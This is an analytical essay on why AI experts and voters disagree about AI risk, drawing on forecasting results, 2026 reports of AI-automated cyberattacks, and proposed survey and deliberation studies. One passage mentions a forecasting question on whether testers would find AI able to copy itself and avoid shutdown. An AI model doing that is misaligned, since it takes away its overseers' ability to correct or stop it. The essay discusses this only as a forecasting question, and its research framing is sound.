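By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute published the first accuracy results that September. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given in 2022 to what actually happened:

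| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat the four as yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. But these were four surprises out of 38 questions, so judging either group by them alone would be unfair. Across all 38, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

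Perhaps people who devote their careers to a technology expect it to advance quickly, and the experts' forecasts on AI were closer for that reason rather than because of special insight. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and were less accurate there. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was about 0.01 million tonnes.

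A group of educated members of the public did much worse than either. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the bottom 3%. This is better evidence for trusting experts than anything in the 2023 survey, because it compares the groups' answers with events. But the tournament's participants had months to research and argue about their forecasts. The questions were also about subjects such as AI benchmarks, bioweapons and renewable energy, not whether AI would harm anyone, and a low score doesn't show whether people were too worried. The experts also did poorly, as the typical participant failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

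The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about extinction, so they have no shared view of AI risk that we could adopt.

Waiting a few more years may not narrow the gap much either. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to spend eight weeks looking for questions whose answers could change their minds by 2030. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close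 only about 5% of the gap between a typical worried participant and sceptic, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

Experts have continued to underestimate AI's progress since the tournament. In late 2025, the median expert on the newer panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems at the time, so 33% meant five correct solutions, but the forecast was still off by about five years.

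These errors matter for the risk gap because experts think faster AI progress is more dangerous. The median expert's forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. An expert who expects slow progress will therefore tend to give a low estimate of risk, which will be too low if AI advances quickly. Self-interest explains this error poorly, since a researcher gains nothing obvious by predicting slow progress in their own field. The public expects even slower progress, so its estimates of risk could also be too low for the same reason.

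### Cyberattacks since 2023

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* covers 18 scenarios, of which major cyberattacks are among the easiest to compare with later events. They belong to the misuse class, where the gap between expert and voter estimates of likelihood was somewhat wider than usual and voter alarmism seemed a natural explanation.

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned of AI-assisted attacks, three weeks after a notice about ARTEX, one of the tools involved. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for AI, describes attacks in which software carries out many of the steps, from finding a way in to stealing the data. Since at least October, attackers had used such tools against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including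 government and law enforcement. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the FBI didn't name the agencies attacked or the people responsible. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, on all levels of government and on critical infrastructure. But officials blamed technical faults for most of the large computer outages that Americans had experienced in the preceding weeks.

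The warnings show that attackers were using AI against important targets within about three years of the survey. A voter who expected this in 2023 was right to disagree with an expert who dismissed it. The warnings are much weaker evidence of whether any attack has been as damaging as the respondents imagined. Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 report in *Threat Modeling*, a collection from the British AI governance research centre GovAI, considers a catastrophic attack on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far.

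It is also hard to tell what AI added, because serious attacks were already common. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that Britain was handling four nationally significant incidents a week in spring 2026, a rate that had been fairly steady since the previous October. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May. Officials linked about three quarters of them to states. If a hostile government uses an AI tool for an attack it would have made anyway, people might disagree about whether to count it as an AI attack.

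The survey's horizon of "a decade or two" runs to 2033 or 2043, so the absence of a disaster by December 2026 is only weak evidence against a high estimate. Someone who expected a 60% chance over 20 years, with the same risk each year, would have expected only about a 13% chance in the first three. If everyone agreed tomorrow that the event had happened, the group with the higher average would score better, even if its answer came only from fear.

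Some forecasting websites have asked more definite questions. Days before the survey began, Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked whether language models would play an important part in a major attack before 2025. The answer was no, but that doesn't refute the voters, who were thinking about a much longer period. The site's final forecast of 0.4% isn't evidence of great foresight either, because it came just before the deadline.

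A precisely worded question can still exclude a major attack. One RAND Forecasting Initiative question about AI and attacks on critical infrastructure counts only attacks in 19 named countries. Poland isn't among them, so an attack that blacked out Warsaw wouldn't count. Forecasts of annual losses avoid some of these difficulties, because nobody has to decide whether a particular attack was major. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. However, the total will include ordinary fraud, and it could rise just because more victims report their losses.

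## Study designs that could separate the explanations

For many years, there will be too few outcomes to score estimates of most of the harms in the 2023 survey. To get an answer sooner, researchers could look for situations in which expert minimisation and voter alarmism would lead to different results, even if nobody knows the right probability of any harm.

### Changing the wording and the blame

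Researchers could ask experts and voters how likely it is that, by the end of 2030, criminals will use AI to shut down at least 20 hospitals for a week and at least 100 patients will die. Each person would get one of four versions of the question at random. Two versions would give only those facts, while the other two would also describe patients dying in dark wards as the monitors go blank. In each pair, one version would end with a statement that most people would blame the company that built the AI system, and the other with a statement that most would blame the criminals.

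All four versions describe the same event, so they have the same right answer. Subtracting the experts' average for one version from their average for another cancels out that answer and leaves a change in the experts' own bias, which the 2023 survey couldn't isolate. Because respondents are randomly assigned a version, researchers can treat differences in their answers between versions as effects of the wording, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains.

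These invented percentages show what each account predicts, with the experts' average estimate first and the voters' second:

| Version | Minimisation | Alarmism | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, criminals to blame | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 |
| Neutral, developers to blame | 20 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 25 / 30 |
| Frightening, criminals to blame | 30 / 30 | 30 / 40 | 30 / 35 |
| Frightening, developers to blame | 20 / 30 | 30 / 40 | 25 / 35 |

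The average gap is 5 points in every column, so an ordinary survey couldn't distinguish the three cases. In the experiment, minimisation lowers the experts' estimates by 10 points when developers are to blame, and alarmism raises the voters' estimates by 10 points when the wording is frightening. In the mixture, both effects occur, at 5 points each.

Researchers would need to measure how each group's estimates change, as well as the gap between them. Voters who distrust AI companies might raise their estimates when they read that a company would be blamed. The gap would then widen on the developer versions, as minimisation predicts, even if the experts' answers stayed the same.

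The experiment would also need many experts. If individual answers vary by about 25 points and each person judges one harm, a sample of 118 would measure the effect of blame on experts with a standard error of about 4.6 points. That might be enough to detect the 10-point effect but not the 5-point one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect, the experiment would need about 780 experts, or some 53,000 invitations at the 2023 survey's response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues got answers from 4,260 researchers, so recruiting 780 is realistic, and asking each expert about several harms would reduce the number needed.

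If answers didn't change, the wording might have been too weak to affect people who read about AI every day. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment with a safeguard against this problem. Participants gave their views on AI, read a packet of texts, and then answered again. Four kinds of packet covered two types of AI system, in language that did or didn't make the system sound human. The researchers added a fifth, called "Doomsday", with articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check that one reading session could measurably change opinions. An experiment on the risk gap could include a similar packet for experts.

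A more serious limitation is that the experiment can detect only biases that change with the wording. A researcher who is fond of AI in general might say 20% for all four versions when the evidence supports 30%, and a voter who dislikes AI might say 40% for all four. The gap would be the same for every version, so the experiment would miss both biases.

### Finding out what experts privately believe

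To test whether experts understate risks on purpose, researchers can try to make honesty safer or more rewarding. The simplest way is to have a random half of the experts answer under their names and the rest anonymously. Higher estimates from the anonymous half would suggest that experts understate the risks in public. But experts who doubt that the survey is really anonymous may understate them there too.

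A list experiment keeps each expert's view hidden even from the researchers, so it protects experts who distrust them. Half of the experts, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a conference paper this year", and report how many are true of them without saying which. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, perhaps "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills a million people". If the first half report an average of 2.1 statements and the second half 2.5, about 40% of experts privately agree with the sensitive statement. If only 30% agree when asked directly, about 10% of all experts are hiding their view.

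That much concealment would be unusual. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) combined the results of earlier list experiments and compared them with direct questions, and the bias in the direct answers was typically less than 10 percentage points. They also note that indirect questions reduce bias but make the results less precise. If people's counts typically vary by about one statement, a list experiment with 118 experts would have a standard error of 18 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 1,600 experts.

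Careless answers can also bias the result. Someone who picks a number at random will average 2 on the shorter list and 2.5 on the longer one. If a fifth of the experts did this and none of the others agreed with the sensitive statement, the estimated share of experts who agreed would still be 10%.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, pays people for honesty even when nobody can check their answers. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. An answer earns more when it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

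score for an answer = log(actual share who gave it ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Suppose the experts choose between "below 10%" and "10% or more" as the probability of some disaster. If 40% choose the higher option and the typical prediction of that share was 25%, each expert who chose it scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.47. If the typical prediction for the lower option was 74%, the other 60% each score about −0.21. A second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions of these shares.

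Answering honestly is an expert's best choice because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others think it is. If she privately favours "10% or more", her own view is evidence that other experts do too. She should therefore expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts, which makes it the best one to give. This reasoning depends on her believing that the others will also answer honestly, and if she expects them to hide their views, honesty may no longer be her best choice.

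Experts and the public have both made predictions of the kind the method needs. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI systems will have conscious experiences, 269 AI researchers and 385 members of the public predicted both groups' answers to a question about a fixed date. Each group expected higher figures from the other group than from its own. On average, researchers predicted 53 for the public and 44 for other researchers, while the public predicted 48 for researchers and 44 for the public. Three of the four median predictions were exactly 50, so many people may have been guessing. Predictions like these would make the payments a poor guide to honesty.

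*Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) tested incentives for honest answers in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists. The incentives led more respondents to admit to questionable research practices, and the effect was larger for practices that psychologists considered harder to defend. Respondents also estimated how common each practice was and how honestly others would report it, which provided further ways to estimate the true rates. If AI experts are deliberately understating risk to protect their profession, paying them for honesty should similarly raise their estimates, most of all for harms that developers cause.

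But a psychologist usually knows whether she left inconvenient results out of a paper, whereas an AI researcher who has talked himself into believing that a risk is 15% isn't hiding a higher estimate. He will say 15% anonymously, leave the sensitive statement out of his count in a list experiment, and expect 15% to earn him the most under the truth serum. If experts' estimates rose under these methods, that would be good evidence of deliberate understatement, but if they didn't, motivated reasoning would remain as plausible as before.

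The same methods could help test the voters' answers. Some voters may set a slider to 80 to express anger at AI companies, even though they privately expect something nearer 40. Paying for honesty should lower those answers, while sincerely frightened voters would have no reason to change theirs.

### Following researchers who change jobs

To find sincere bias, researchers could follow the same people as their interests change. They might survey a few thousand doctoral students in AI every six months for ten years, and record who joins an AI company, who stays in a university and who later leaves a company. These invented figures show how the results might look:

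| | Estimate before the move | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Joined an AI company | 20% | 22% |
| Stayed in a university | 26% | 34% |

The difference between the groups grew from 6 points to 12. The first 6 points existed before anyone changed jobs, so they look like self-selection, which Kestin and Soares mention as a possible reason for low estimates among AI researchers. The other 6 might come from the job. Both groups lived through the same two years of AI news, so news alone doesn't easily explain why their estimates moved apart. Minimisation would have more support if people's estimates rose again after they left the companies and sold their shares.

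A change of view can cause a change of job, which makes the job's own effect hard to isolate. A student who stops worrying about AI in March may apply to a company in April and start work in September. If researchers surveyed her only in January and the following January, the job would seem to have lowered her estimate. An employee who becomes alarmed may resign, which would make it look as if leaving had freed him to worry. Frequent surveys would help, since a fall that began before the application can't be an effect of the salary.

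Researchers could also study job changes that people didn't choose. When a company closes an entire office, the staff lose their jobs whatever they think about AI. When a hiring freeze cancels half of a company's job offers, the graduates who lost their offers wanted the same jobs as those who kept them. If the choice of offers to cancel was unrelated to the graduates' opinions, a later difference in opinion between the two groups would be much better evidence that working at the company changes people's minds.

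If someone's estimate of AI risk changes after they join an AI company, that might not be evidence of bias, because employees learn things that outsiders don't. A new employee could lower her estimate after seeing how carefully the company tests its models, or raise it after seeing what the unreleased ones can do. Comparing colleagues in the same team would partly deal with this problem. If a financial stake leads people to understate the risk, then when two engineers see the same test results but one owns far more shares, the one with more shares should give the lower estimate.

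The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel could be a starting point, but it is too small. If a tenth of its 76 industry members changed employer each year, there would be only seven or eight moves a year to study. Confidentiality agreements might also keep company staff from answering, and the most alarmed people might leave AI altogether and stop replying.

### Splitting the gap into parts

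Researchers can also learn more from an ordinary survey if it records relevant characteristics of each respondent. They could then use the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since the early 1970s (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010, *Decomposition Methods in Economics*). It is best known for measuring how much of a pay gap between men and women comes from differences in characteristics such as experience. The method works for any continuous quantity (Hlavac, *oaxaca*), so it could also be applied to estimates of AI risk.

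The first step is to fit a regression to each group's answers, which shows how estimates vary with each characteristic. The researchers then multiply the difference between the groups' averages on a characteristic by its effect in one of the groups. In symbols, with *x* for a characteristic's average and *β* for its effect:

risk gap = sum of [*x*(voters) − *x*(experts)] × *β*(experts) + unexplained remainder

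Suppose voters put the risk of a harm at 32% and experts put it at 20%, a gap of 12 points. The ages and shares of women below come from the 2023 survey, and the other figures are invented.

| Characteristic | Voters | Experts | Effect among experts | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 44 | 32 | −0.1 points per year | −1.2 |
| Women | 48% | 12% | +10 points for women | +3.6 |
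| Score on an AI knowledge test | 3 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 | −0.8 points per mark | +4.0 |
| Chance that AI will match the best humans by 2030 | 20% | 40% | +1.2 points per 10% | −2.4 |
| Total explained | | | | +4.0 |
| Unexplained remainder | | | | +8.0 |

A negative contribution means that a factor narrows the gap. In this example, voters expect slower progress than experts do, which lowers the voters' estimates. If both groups expected the same progress, the gap would be 2.4 points wider.

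The remaining 8 points include the effect of everything the survey didn't measure, such as nationality, political views or a habit of answering 50% when unsure, so they shouldn't be treated as a measure of bias. Even if the researchers had measured everything relevant, the remainder would combine both groups' errors, as the whole gap does.

The size of the remainder also depends on an arbitrary choice between the experts' figures and the voters'. Suppose that each extra mark on the knowledge test lowers estimates by 0.8 points among experts but 2 points among voters, and that the other effects are the same in both groups. If the researchers use the voters' figures, knowledge contributes 10 points and the remainder shrinks from 8 points to 2. IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* warns about this sensitivity, and adds that the method relies on strong assumptions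 that researchers can't test. Extrapolation is a particular problem here, because hardly any voters know as much about AI as the experts do, so researchers have to infer what a well-informed voter would say mostly from the answers of less informed ones.

The explained part of the gap can also include bias. If women give higher estimates partly because they are more afraid, some of the 3.6 points attributed to sex would reflect alarm. If experts learn mostly reassuring arguments because those suit them, some of the 4 points attributed to knowledge would reflect motivated reasoning. A decomposition is more useful for ruling explanations out. If age, sex and expected progress accounted for almost the whole gap, there would be less need for expert optimism or voter alarmism to explain it, though either could still contribute.

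### What people think after a weekend of discussion

A deliberative poll tests whether the public's estimates change after people receive information and debate it. Researchers survey a representative sample, send the participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, and then survey them again. A control group answers only the two surveys. If voter alarmism explains the gap, the participants' likelihood estimates should fall compared with the control group's. Estimates that held steady or rose would weaken that explanation.

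Several polls of this kind have covered AI, though mostly everyday uses. The largest took place in October 2023, the same month as the survey of experts and voters. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report on 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States who spent a weekend discussing how AI chatbots should behave. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country:

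| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

This is what we'd expect if information calms people, but the participants also became more aware of AI's faults. The share of Americans who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57.3% to 69.0%. In Germany, agreement that chatbots raise concerns about privacy and data security rose from 59.1% to 68.8%. People seem to have learned about AI's benefits and problems at the same time, so a more positive overall view doesn't show that they came to think harm less likely.

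The percentages also compare participants' answers with their own earlier answers, not with those of the 1,108 people in the control groups. Chang and colleagues made the stricter comparison with the control groups for 36 policy questions. In the United States, only four showed a statistically significant effect of deliberation, and chance alone would produce about two. The largest effect was a fall in support for chatbots that use people's past conversations without telling them, so on that point discussion made Americans more cautious. Meta, which sells AI products, sponsored the study, although an outside advisory committee vetted the briefing materials.

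Other deliberations have mostly moved opinion in AI's favour. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* describes a poll with a control group in which people considered using AI to resettle refugees, help people on welfare find work, and inform parole decisions. Participants became more supportive overall as they learned about these uses. At another Meta forum in October 2024, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. In several of the countries, participants came to see AI as considerably more beneficial, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

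*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports on discussions of AI agents among Americans and Indians in November 2025. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to those too if users had safeguards such as approving each action. People who were simply alarmed by AI would probably have distinguished less between uses.

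None of these results settles the argument about the risk gap, because a person can support an AI system in a welfare office and still think that terrorists will probably use AI. A useful poll would ask people how likely they think specific harms are, including frightening ones, before and after the discussion.

A deliberation study would also have to account for who volunteers. For the 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans, of whom 393 took part. Before a Swiss citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025, organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing and able to give up four days. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 49.2% of those 177 volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44.0% of everyone who answered. The organisers partly corrected for this when they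 drew the final 40 participants. But weighting by education cannot correct for volunteers being more willing to change their minds, as people who sign up for a four-day debate may well be.

The choice of speakers could matter even more. Estimates rose at the Harvard event, where the main speaker warned of extinction, and a weekend with optimistic engineers might lower them. To measure how much people defer to speakers, researchers could give every discussion group the same written briefing but randomly assign some groups to question company engineers and others to question specialists in AI risk. If estimates fell only in the groups that met the engineers, deference would be a better explanation than fading fear. If estimates fell in both kinds of group and were still lower a month later, voter alarmism would have much stronger support than it has now.

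Experts could go through the same weekend. Many of the experts in Field's survey had never heard of basic ideas in AI safety, so they may also have something to learn. If the gap closed mainly because the experts' estimates rose, voter alarmism would be hard to defend as the explanation.
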